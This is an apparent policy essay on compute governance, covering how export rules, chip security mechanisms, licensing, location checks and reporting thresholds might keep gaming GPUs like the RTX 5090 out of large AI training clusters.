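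Estimates based on revenue could badly underestimate or overestimate the compute these cards provide. If NVIDIA reports the $35 billion from these orders as workstation revenue, Epoch's current method would count none of the cards. If NVIDIA reports it as datacentre revenue and a researcher assumes the money bought B300s at about $43,000 each, the estimate would be about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, twice the real figure. However, $35 billion is more than NVIDIA earned from all its non-datacentre products in the last fiscal year, so an attentive researcher would notice a jump in either segment.

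The effect depends on how many cards are delivered. If buyers receive only 5% to 10% of their orders, as NVIDIA reportedly told some partners, the cards would add 45,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is still more than the 21,000 in the gaming example, and these buyers want the cards mainly for AI.

### Which data would narrow the range?

NVIDIA could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing unit sales for each product and region. Even one sales figure can help. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip company, reported in its annual report that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch used the company's revenue figures to estimate that about 7,200 of these were small chips for other devices, leaving 110,232 of its main AI chip. Similar figures for the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 5500 would show how many dies went into each product, but not what buyers did with them.

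If NVIDIA and its distributors recorded each card's serial number and first buyer, a regulator could tell if one company had bought 10,000 cards. The records would become less accurate as people resold their cards, and wouldn't show whether a card was training a model or running a game.

Cloud companies' customer records are better evidence of use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring based on them as possible now. It also reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, although researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. But each cloud company's records cover only its own customers, not the cards that developers own.

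A survey could help with those cards. If researchers checked a random sample of 2,000 RTX 5090s and found that owners used 5% for AI, they would know the true share to within about one percentage point. In the million-card example, that would narrow the estimate to between 17,000 and 25,000 H100-equivalents by TPP. But a random sample could easily miss a few buyers with thousands of cards each, so researchers would need serial-number records or sales data to find them.

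## Can features built into a chip keep gaming cards out of training clusters?

When NVIDIA cuts a card's specifications, every owner gets a slower card. The alternative is to keep the card fast but build in a feature that makes it hard to combine thousands of cards. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public for such designs and suggested that it could exempt chips with an effective enough limit from 3A090.

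The exemption would be more useful for gaming cards now than it was then. Since November 2026, a distributor has needed a licence to send RTX 5090s to a shop in Singapore. BIS would have much less reason to require that licence if the cards were useless in a cluster.

In BIS's example, a product could contain up to 256 AI chips that exchange data at full speed, together with their processors and network cards. Data transfer between the product and the outside world would be limited to 1 GB a second in at least one direction. BIS asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, and for their cost, timeline and likely demand.

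In January 2024, RAND, a US research institute, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that introduced two designs, the "fixed set" and "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how both would work.

### Fixed sets

In a fixed set, a chip communicates at full speed only with a small group of named chips:

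1. The maker gives each chip a secret key, stored in a protected circuit (a "root of trust") that the owner can't read.
2. The maker records which chips belong to the same set.
3. Before two chips exchange data at full speed, each uses its key to prove its identity to the other.
4. Traffic to anything outside the set is limited to a low rate.
5. A chip that detects altered firmware or an added chip disables itself.

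A cluster of 3,250 H100s, the number needed for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, would become about 13 sets of 256. For the 290-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, each set would have to send about 1.2 terabytes after every update. At 1 GB a second, that would take 19 minutes, while the arithmetic would take 22 seconds. Repairs would also be difficult, because a replacement chip isn't a member of the set. O'Gara and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the repair problem by letting a chip work with any authorised chips, up to a maximum number that a regulator can change.

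*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests putting a tamper-resistant bandwidth limit on gaming cards so that companies could export them freely. Most gaming PCs have one graphics card, so the set of cards allowed to communicate at full speed would contain only that card.

But BIS's figure of 1 GB a second would be far too high if it applied to each card separately. In the example of 15,300 RTX 5090s, each card sends about 8 GB per update. At 1 GB a second this takes 8 seconds, much less time than the computation takes, and the cards could send some of the data while still computing. If 256 cards shared 1 GB a second, each would get about 4 MB a second, and sending 8 GB would take over half an hour. A limit for gaming cards would have to be closer to 4 MB a second per card.

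Gamers would notice a limit of 4 MB a second on data going into the card, because games load many gigabytes of images and models through the PCIe slot. Most players with desktop cards might not notice the same limit on data coming out, because these cards send their pictures straight to the monitor through their own sockets. Someone running a small language model at home would be fine too, because the answers are only text. Video editors would be worse off, and so would owners of laptops that pass finished frames back through the main processor, since uncompressed frames at 1920 by 1080 pixels, 120 times a second, take up about 1 GB a second.

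The limit also has to apply at the PCIe slot, which makes it imprecise. Gaming cards have no NVLink, so everything they send to other cards passes through the slot and the PC's processor. The card can't easily detect whether the processor will display the data, save it or forward it to another machine. O'Gara and colleagues note that the processor can detect only its own connections and may not have information about the layout of the whole cluster.

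Any such number will also go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues expected decentralised training to become a larger problem for limits on cluster size even before developers showed, with Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, how far they can compress the traffic. A limit of 4 MB a second would still have badly hampered the training of Pluralis-8B, because its contributors' typical download speed was about 20 times higher. But if compression keeps improving, that limit may soon be too high.

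Some of the hardware already exists. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, though NVLink would probably need its own. Sharing a die could help, because any such circuit NVIDIA adds for its server cards will also be in the gaming cards that use the same die. O'Gara and colleagues expect mechanisms that need significant changes to the chip to take several years to reach production.

### Offline licensing

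Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital licence, which is unrelated to the export licences that BIS issues. The system consists of the licence, a meter and a way of slowing the chip.

1. A licence provider, such as a regulator, signs a file that permits a certain amount of work.
2. The chip checks the signature against a key stored in memory that the owner can't change. It also checks that the licence is for this particular chip and is newer than the last one used.
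3. The meter counts the chip's work.
4. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one.

The idea has commercial precedents. Intel sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips, and many personal computers will not start if their firmware lacks a valid signature.

For gaming cards, the hard part is deciding what to meter. O'Gara and colleagues report that clock cycles are a good single measure, because they are easy to count and track the arithmetic in training fairly well. But clock cycles also add up during gaming. If each card's yearly allowance let someone play eight hours a day, it would come to 2,920 hours, enough for a 90-day training run, which takes 2,160 hours.

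Monthly licences would work better. An allowance of 240 hours a month is enough for the same player, but a cluster that runs day and night would use it up in ten days. To finish on time, the operator would need three times as many cards, about 46,000 instead of 15,300, which would raise the cost of the cards from $31 million to $92 million. That would deter some buyers, though probably not a large company or a government. The provider could also refuse licences to a known cluster, but it would have to know which cards the cluster contains.

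Other meters could count matrix operations, memory transfers or data sent over PCIe. In the cluster example, each card sends at least 1.3 terabytes an hour if its data transfers keep pace with its calculations, far more than a desktop card should send during gaming. The laptop in the earlier example would send 3.6 terabytes an hour, so it would need a different limit.

Most players would notice little if the driver renewed licences automatically. A card in a PC that stayed offline would eventually slow down, and every card would slow down if the licence provider had a long outage or closed. A million RTX 5090s with monthly licences would need 12 million renewals a year. O'Gara and colleagues list licensing even hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem.

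The added security circuits appear to need little silicon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million. That is 0.5% of the transistors in an H100 and a slightly smaller share of those in the GB202 die. Another design puts a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure. The cheapest option would use the counters that chips already have, but chipmakers built those for finding faults, and this option is the easiest for an owner to tamper with.

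A minimal version for existing datacentre chips might need only a firmware update and about a year of work. It would need protected storage, firmware checks and a block on reinstalling older firmware. CNAS says NVIDIA's latest datacentre GPUs have similar checks and blocks, but doubts that they would stop someone with physical access.

A stronger version would take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

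### Location verification

A simpler proposal is to check which country a chip is in. Servers at known locations send the chip a message, and it signs a reply with its secret key. The signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay gives a maximum distance. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Combining the delays from several servers can narrow the area.

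Location verification could show that an RTX 5090 sold in Singapore is now in China, but not that the card is in a cluster. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* puts the precision at tens to hundreds of miles, so the method could not distinguish 15,000 cards in one warehouse from 15,000 spread across homes in a large city. It also would not affect a cluster in a country where the cards are legal.

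Location checks are popular because they could be available soon. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to develop, and says the H100 may already have the core functions. Burga proposes accepting location checks as a security feature 60 days after a new rule, and features that throttle performance after ten months.

Burga's larger idea is to give easier export terms to chips with these features. An exception in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since withdrawn, would have let companies in many countries each receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, or about 4,000 RTX 5090s. Burga wanted to lower this to 3.2 million TPP, or about 480 cards, in less trusted countries, except for chips with approved security features. The same approach could work with other licence requirements. BIS doesn't appear to have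 granted the exemption it suggested in 2023.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Under its main provision, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

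The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations and location signals. The Commerce Department would choose among these measures, so the law might not change the chips. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random, which gives a dishonest owner time to move chips. Inspecting thousands of private owners would be impossible anyway.

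As introduced in 2025, the bill covered chips in 3A090 and related entries. If the final text keeps that definition, it would cover the RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5080, so the tracking requirement would also not apply to the cards that exporters can already ship without notifying BIS.

The Chip Security Act became more likely to pass in December 2026. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill appeared on 8 December and includes the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers, which Bloomberg expected within days.

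### Can a card slow only the unwanted work?

NVIDIA has used built-in features to restrict gaming cards before. In February 2021, during a shortage, it announced that the RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and run them at about half speed. Games ran normally. NVIDIA later extended the limit to other cards of the same generation and sold separate cards for miners. By mid-2022, miners had defeated the limiter and restored full speed.

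That precedent is discouraging because NVIDIA had fairly good conditions for success. It wanted the limit, controlled the hardware and drivers, and had to recognise only one well-known calculation. AI workloads are much harder to distinguish, because developers use many kinds of model and keep changing them. Games also use neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so a rule that slowed all matrix multiplication would slow those games too.

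*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a more recent paper, proposes placing the limit deeper in the chip, using circuits that restrict its internal memory system while it is running. The circuits are meant to slow down an AI system that may be behaving dangerously, not to enforce export rules. Ma and Forzani simulated an A100 running parts of several language models, and cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level or made one delay eight times as long.

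| Change | Performance lost while reading a prompt | Performance lost while writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less shared on-chip cache | 80% | negligible |
| Slower responses from that cache | negligible | 80% |
| Slower responses from main memory | negligible | 30% |
| Lower clock speed for on-chip links | 87% | not given |
| Lower clock speed for main memory | not given | 68% |

The two columns differ so much because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one by one. Training also processes many tokens at once, so a smaller cache seems the most likely of these changes to slow it. If training also lost 80% of its speed, a cluster would need five times as many cards, or about 76,500 RTX 5090s for the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run. This is a guess, because the simulations tested running models rather than training them.

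The overhead is tiny. Ma and Forzani estimate fewer than about 10,000 extra flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and the chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than 60 microseconds on an A100. Their changes build on circuits designers already understand. But they simulated a datacentre chip from 2020, and nobody has shown how the same circuits would affect games.

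The design also does not specify how the chip would determine when to slow down. Ma and Forzani treat detection as a separate problem, to be solved by a classifier on the chip or a signed command from a trusted authority. For gaming cards, detection is most of the problem. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million owners, 10,000 gamers would have slow cards.

### A card that behaves more like a console

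The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would use a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The processor could report on the chip's work or enforce rules, which participating governments could agree to update later. In principle, it could apply any of the limits described above.

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards. They think most of the mechanisms against misuse would suit these cards poorly, and that the administrative cost and the harm to trade would outweigh the benefit. They mention a cheaper option, in which governments encourage makers to sell most powerful consumer chips in a restricted form that, like a games console, makes it hard to run arbitrary software. A small tax on unrestricted cards, or on fast networking, might be enough.

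People who only play games would lose nothing, but students, hobbyists and small studios would lose a lot because they buy gaming cards to run their own software. *Asuka-FM*, trained on a single RTX 4090, would have needed an unrestricted card and perhaps had to pay the tax. A bandwidth limit would not have affected that project, since a single card doesn't exchange data with other cards, but it would have affected the 96 cards that trained Puro-2B. Of the two approaches, the bandwidth limit seems much better aimed at clusters.

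### Are the objections strong enough to rule these features out?

A licensing system gives attackers a new target, because anyone who controlled it might be able to slow millions of cards. CNAS replies that several parties, including governments and companies, could have to agree to each licence, and says it doesn't advocate a remote off switch. It contrasts the security module in Apple's phones, which protects the user, with the US government's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door.

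The other difficulty is that the owner may be the attacker. Companies usually design security features to protect owners from outsiders, but here the feature has to withstand an owner who can physically tamper with the card. An earlier report by CNAS (2024) suggests that it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent traces, if inspectors can occasionally look at the hardware. That might work for a registered datacentre, but not for a gaming card in a home or in a warehouse that no inspector knows about.

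Burga's answer is to make the limit expensive to remove from each card, which matters more than making it impossible to remove. If removal cost $100 a card, someone with 15,300 RTX 5090s would pay about $1.5 million, only 5% on top of the price of the cards. At $2,000 a card, the total cost would be double the price of the cards, and an H100 cluster might be better value. The mining limiter shows the danger of a weak limit, since a workaround that works on every card costs very little per card.

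On privacy, Burga argues that a location check reveals only a rough area and nothing about the work on the chip. This is convincing, at least for PCs that are already online, because an internet address usually reveals about as much. Meters are more intrusive, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that a regulator with too much information or control could hinder legitimate work and restrict personal freedom. They therefore want strict limits on what information leaves the chip.

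The industry worries mainly about sales. In March 2026 the trade body SIA, whose members include NVIDIA, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster said NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company didn't respond to questions about his account, so the claim rests on his recollection. His account is also about tracking, which is much easier than limiting clusters.

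NVIDIA might gain from limits on gaming cards, since they would help it keep its product tiers apart. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the US policy institute IAPS, notes that the driver licence already bars many of these cards from datacentres, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that built-in limits could help enforce such terms. IAPS adds that NVIDIA's incentive could reverse if gaming cards became its only way into the Chinese AI market. The huge Chinese orders for the RTX PRO 5500 suggest that this concern was reasonable, although that is a workstation card.

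Foreign buyers may not trust an American chip with a built-in control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged back doors in the H20 chip, which NVIDIA denied existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs that experts from several countries can check, or two security processors from rival groups of countries whose outputs must match. They give an example added cost of 5% to 10%, which would be $100 to $200 on an RTX 5090. That is a large increase for gamers, who would get no benefit from it. Such designs would also take years of cooperation between governments that currently cooperate very little on chips.

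The hardest objection to answer is that cards already sold lack these features. Makers could offer a firmware update, but owners who want to use the cards in training clusters would have no reason to install it. Aarne and Petrie think recalling gaming cards would be impractical, and conclude that limits on new ones might do little to stop a malicious buyer. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement might cut that number to about a third.

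The problem shrinks a little with time. IAPS expected datacentre GPUs to be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. The first RTX 5090s will be ten years old by then. They may still be useful for running models or training small ones, but a cluster of them would be a poor way to compete with the leading developers.

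## Can limits on quantity, buyers and access do what chip limits cannot?

Makers can only add built-in features to cards they haven't sold yet, but rules on how many chips someone gathers, who holds them and who uses them can also apply to older cards. In principle, such rules can ignore product tiers, because someone who puts 10,000 graphics cards in one hall isn't using them for personal gaming. The US government moved in this direction with its interim final rule of 19 November 2026, but it still uses the existing chip list to decide which cards the rule covers.

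### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that couldn't buy restricted chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that firms such as Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to build datacentres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

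The new rule controls renting by restricting the hardware. Anyone who exports controlled chips, or moves them between or within foreign countries, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a datacentre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based, or with an ultimate parent based, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case.

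Morrison Foerster describe several features that make the control broader than it first appears:

- **Linked datacentres count together.** These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **A later change of use counts.** If a datacentre starts with European customers and later passes the limit with Chinese ones, it needs a licence then, even if its owner took no part in the original export.
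- **Foreign-made servers don't escape.** US export rules often ignore a small share of US content in a foreign product, but this control doesn't.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a person deliberately avoids the facts, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects datacentres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

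Datacentres that were providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products in an online shop or posts in a social media feed, because BIS believes they don't pose the same security threat. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the customer must use the access only for this purpose and meet reporting requirements. This is a limit on use in the strict sense, and it is hard to check because a recommender system runs on the same chips as a language model, and an operator can switch from one to the other without changing the hardware.

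### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

The table divides the limit by the TPP of several products to give the number of each that would reach it. 3A090 doesn't cover the last two, so they don't count towards the limit and their figures are hypothetical.

| Product | Tier | TPP | In 3A090? | Cards for 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | datacentre | 15,830 | yes | 760 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server | datacentre | about 8,000 | yes | 1,500 |
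| RTX 5090 | gaming | about 6,700 | yes | 1,800 |
| L40S | datacentre | 5,864 | yes | 2,050 |
| L4 | datacentre | 1,936 | yes | 6,200 |
| RTX 5080 | gaming | about 3,600 | no | 3,300 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | gaming | 2,566 | no | 4,700 |

BIS says the control prevents the use of enough chips to train or run advanced models. For training, the limit leaves a fair margin. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, less than a quarter of the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. They would need a little over a year to reach that threshold. The 135 or so B200s that trained Covenant-72B over the internet have a combined TPP of about 4.8 million, or 40% of the limit.

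The limit is stricter for gaming cards because their TPP reflects a mode that most training doesn't use. In 16-bit training with 32-bit sums, 1,800 RTX 5090s would take more than two years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

It also limits the rate of computation, not the total. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, while one who rents 700 for five years doesn't, although the second could train a far larger model. A limit on the rate is easier to apply when a chip changes hands, because nobody knows yet how long the customer will use it.

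It is less certain whether a datacentre has to add together what all its Chinese customers rent. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity". If ten unrelated companies each rent 1.5 million TPP from the same datacentre, their total is above the limit but no single customer is. Morrison Foerster regard the threshold and the method of adding up rentals as key issues for industry to comment on.

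### Do slower gaming cards count?

The control applies to processors in 3A090, computers containing them and a few related items. An RTX 5080 is outside 3A090 because its TPP is below 4,800 and it isn't a datacentre product. Shipping 10,000 of them to a datacentre therefore doesn't require a licence under this rule.

The table compares such a cluster with one of 760 H100s. The comparison is based on 40% utilisation and the usual 16-bit training mode, in which an RTX 5080 performs about 113 trillion operations a second. The prices are $999 for an RTX 5080, as at launch, and about $25,000 for an H100.

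| | 760 H100s | 10,000 RTX 5080s |
|---|---|---|
| Total TPP | 12 million | 36 million |
| Licence needed if the users are Chinese companies | yes | no |
| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Memory | 61 TB | 160 TB |
| Power draw of the cards | 0.5 MW | 3.6 MW |
| Cost of the cards | $19 million | $10 million |

The gaming cluster's TPP is three times the limit, and the cluster could do 50% more training than the H100s. Forty per cent utilisation is probably optimistic for cards with 16 GB of memory each, because the developer would have to split a large model into many small pieces. At the 24% that Pluralis-8B reached over the internet, the gaming cluster would still perform 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nearly as many as the H100s.

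The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same AD104 die. A datacentre that gives Chinese companies access to 6,300 L4s needs a licence, but it wouldn't need one for 6,300 RTX 4070 Tis, which have a third more TPP.

I think this gap comes mainly from the chip list, not the remote-access rule. The list leaves out chips that people are buying in large numbers, and a limit on quantity can't compensate for that. A Chinese company can import RTX 5080s without a licence under 3A090, so it has little reason to rent them in Malaysia. The same is true of the RTX PRO 5500, an 84 GB workstation card. Chinese companies have ordered more than three million of these, and even 5% of that order would give them roughly 700 million TPP, almost 60 times the new limit.

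A further question is which chips count towards the limit when a datacentre has both kinds of card. Suppose it gives Chinese companies access to 700 H100s and 1,000 RTX 5080s. The H100s come to 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit if only chips in 3A090 count, but counting every chip brings the total to 14.7 million, which is above it. Before November, the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, told licence applicants to calculate aggregate TPP by adding up the integrated circuits in each item for export. That instruction covers shipments but doesn't specify which chips in a building to include.

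The rule can also catch harmless uses of a shared die. A Chinese games company might rent 2,100 L40Ss in Singapore to stream games to players who don't own a graphics card. This is graphics work on the same die as the RTX 4090, but the chips together exceed 12 million TPP and the exemption covers only recommender systems. The datacentre would have to apply for a licence and explain the use.

### How would BIS find out?

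This control doesn't affect an ordinary gamer, because one card is far below the limit. The burden falls on datacentre operators and their suppliers, who have to trace who ultimately owns each customer and keep checking in case the ownership changes.

BIS has few ways to detect a breach from outside. A datacentre's power supply and chip purchases don't show who logs in. The evidence is in contracts, payment records and usage logs, most of them abroad and held by the operator. BIS relies instead on the operator's need for more chips, because a company that loses access to NVIDIA's next generation may lose its business. It also threatens import restrictions or tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should work well on a large operator that replaces its hardware every few years, but much less well on the owner of a warehouse of RTX 5090s who doesn't plan to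 buy anything else.

The legal basis is also in some doubt. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable". The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the argument by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access by foreign persons. When Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* appeared, the House of Representatives had passed the Act, but it wasn't yet law. Until Congress acts, the control depends on chips moving or changing use abroad. It doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States, since BIS describes it as a control on overseas datacentres.

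The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also be reluctant to enforce the rule, which it may not have wanted. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end".

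### Earlier limits on quantity

The AI Diffusion Rule, since withdrawn, would have combined its yearly limit on chips per company with reporting requirements. A company that used the exception for small orders would have had to certify that it met the conditions and tell BIS when it reached its maximum. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, exporters would also have had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more.

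The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the rule covered far too much, controlling mainstream products for datacentres and consumers "regardless of use case or cluster size". The remote-access control partly addresses this objection because it applies only to datacentres above a certain size. The licence requirement for Singapore and four other countries does not address it, because it has no minimum quantity.

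Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, took an approach that suits shared dies better. It didn't prohibit anything. It required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

1. The machines were in a single datacentre.
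2. Network links of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them.
3. Their theoretical maximum was at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for training AI.

The order had no chip list, no datacentre test and no minimum TPP per card, so a cluster of RTX 5080s counted the same way as a cluster of H100s. The network condition excluded gaming PCs in people's homes, however many there were. A cluster of gaming cards with the fast network needed for large-scale training would have met that condition.

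The weakness was the size of the threshold. The table shows how many cards would reach it, using dense rates.

| Number format | H100s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, with 32-bit sums | 101,000 | 477,000 |
| 8-bit, fastest mode | 50,500 | 119,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 60,000 |

At 8 bits, the threshold equals 800 million TPP, 67 times the limit in the new rule. At 16 bits, the 15,300 RTX 5090s that could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days would have reached only 3% of the threshold. The order also didn't specify a number format, and the choice of format changes the RTX 5090's performance by a factor of eight.

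A high threshold kept the burden small. In September 2024, BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports and raising the network speed condition to 300 gigabits a second. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

A reporting rule that followed the order's structure but counted every chip, with a threshold of around 12 million TPP, would cover the 10,000 RTX 5080s in the earlier example. It would also cover animation studios and game-streaming companies, but they would only have to file a report. That seems a much lighter burden than a licence, and it would give the government a list of clusters, which it currently lacks. An owner who wanted to hide a cluster could still fail to report it. The government would have to check the reports against sales records or power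 use to notice, and a cluster drawing a few megawatts wouldn't stand out.

### What do treaty drafts do about gaming cards?

International proposals have to define an AI chip for many countries, and some set much lower limits. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty defines AI chips broadly, including GPUs and other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Countries would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Smaller sets of chips could stay where they are, as long as nobody combines them.

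The draft doesn't need an exemption for gamers, because one RTX 5090 is only 0.42 H100-equivalents by TPP. The limit is equivalent to 38 RTX 5090s, or 76 if the conversion uses 16-bit training speed. The Tsinghua team that trained Puro-2B started below the limit with 24 cards and later used 96, which exceeds it by either measure.

The draft's definition of a cluster could cover places that hold many gaming cards for ordinary reasons. It counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place. An internet café with 50 RTX 5090 PCs in one room has about 21 H100-equivalents, so on a literal reading it would have to move its PCs to a monitored facility. The same could apply to a shop's stockroom. The parties could narrow the definition, for example by requiring fast network links as Executive Order 14110 did, but then someone would have to inspect the network.

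Low limits are also harder to enforce. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, which no power company would find suspicious. The draft asks countries to monitor chip sales for signs that someone is building a new cluster, and this monitoring would require good records of small purchases.

MIRI's case for a low limit is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a limit that looks too strict now may be too generous later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, made a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and suggested a limit of eight top GPUs from 2024, equivalent to about 19 RTX 5090s. How convincing this is depends on how dangerous one thinks a small cluster could become. Aarne and Petrie reached the opposite conclusion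 and would probably exempt consumer GPUs.

A registry of chip owners could support either approach if it covered resales as well as first buyers. This would involve a modest number of companies for H100s, but for gaming cards it would mean tracking millions of people, many of whom will sell their cards online after three years without reporting the sale. A registry limited to people or companies with more than, say, 20 cards would exempt nearly all of them, but it would rely on the large holders it is meant to find to report themselves.

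### Sales to Chinese-owned companies

US export rules already depend partly on who the buyer is. An exporter needs a licence, or an exception such as NAC, to supply 3A090 chips to a Chinese-owned company, even outside China. Some exporters wondered whether this still applied after the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

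The confirmation covers the processor classes in 3A090 and the computers that contain them, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns each buyer. It adds that the guidance did not require legitimate datacentre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

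This requirement has no minimum quantity. If a Chinese-owned design studio in Berlin orders one RTX 5090 from a dealer in Poland, the dealer is legally supposed to notify BIS first. Yet the same studio could rent 1,700 of the cards from a datacentre in Frankfurt without reaching the limit for remote access. The rules differ because only a buyer can move the card to China. But an online dealer can't realistically check every customer's parent company, and BIS can't realistically notice the sale of one card. For gaming hardware, the requirement probably works only on large orders and on sellers with compliance departments.

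### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies can use their customer records to spot large training runs on any product tier, but the legal duty to check customers is still patchy.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large AI model, but it doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal. The government has imposed similar duties one deal at a time. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) cites the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that came with licences for certain Middle Eastern countries, and the customer checks in the January 2026 policy on chips for China. The November rule adds a more general duty for datacentres abroad. Companies decide for themselves whether to do more, such as asking domestic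 customers for a passport.

The privacy objection is strongest for small customers. Someone who rents one RTX 4090 for a weekend shouldn't have to prove their identity to a government standard, and a company can avoid this by checking only customers who exceed a certain amount of use. A 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run on 15,300 RTX 5090s takes 33 million card-hours. Puro-2B took about 22,000, and *Asuka-FM* took 149. If checks began at 100,000 card-hours, neither project would have faced one, but the large run would face one after 0.3% of its work.

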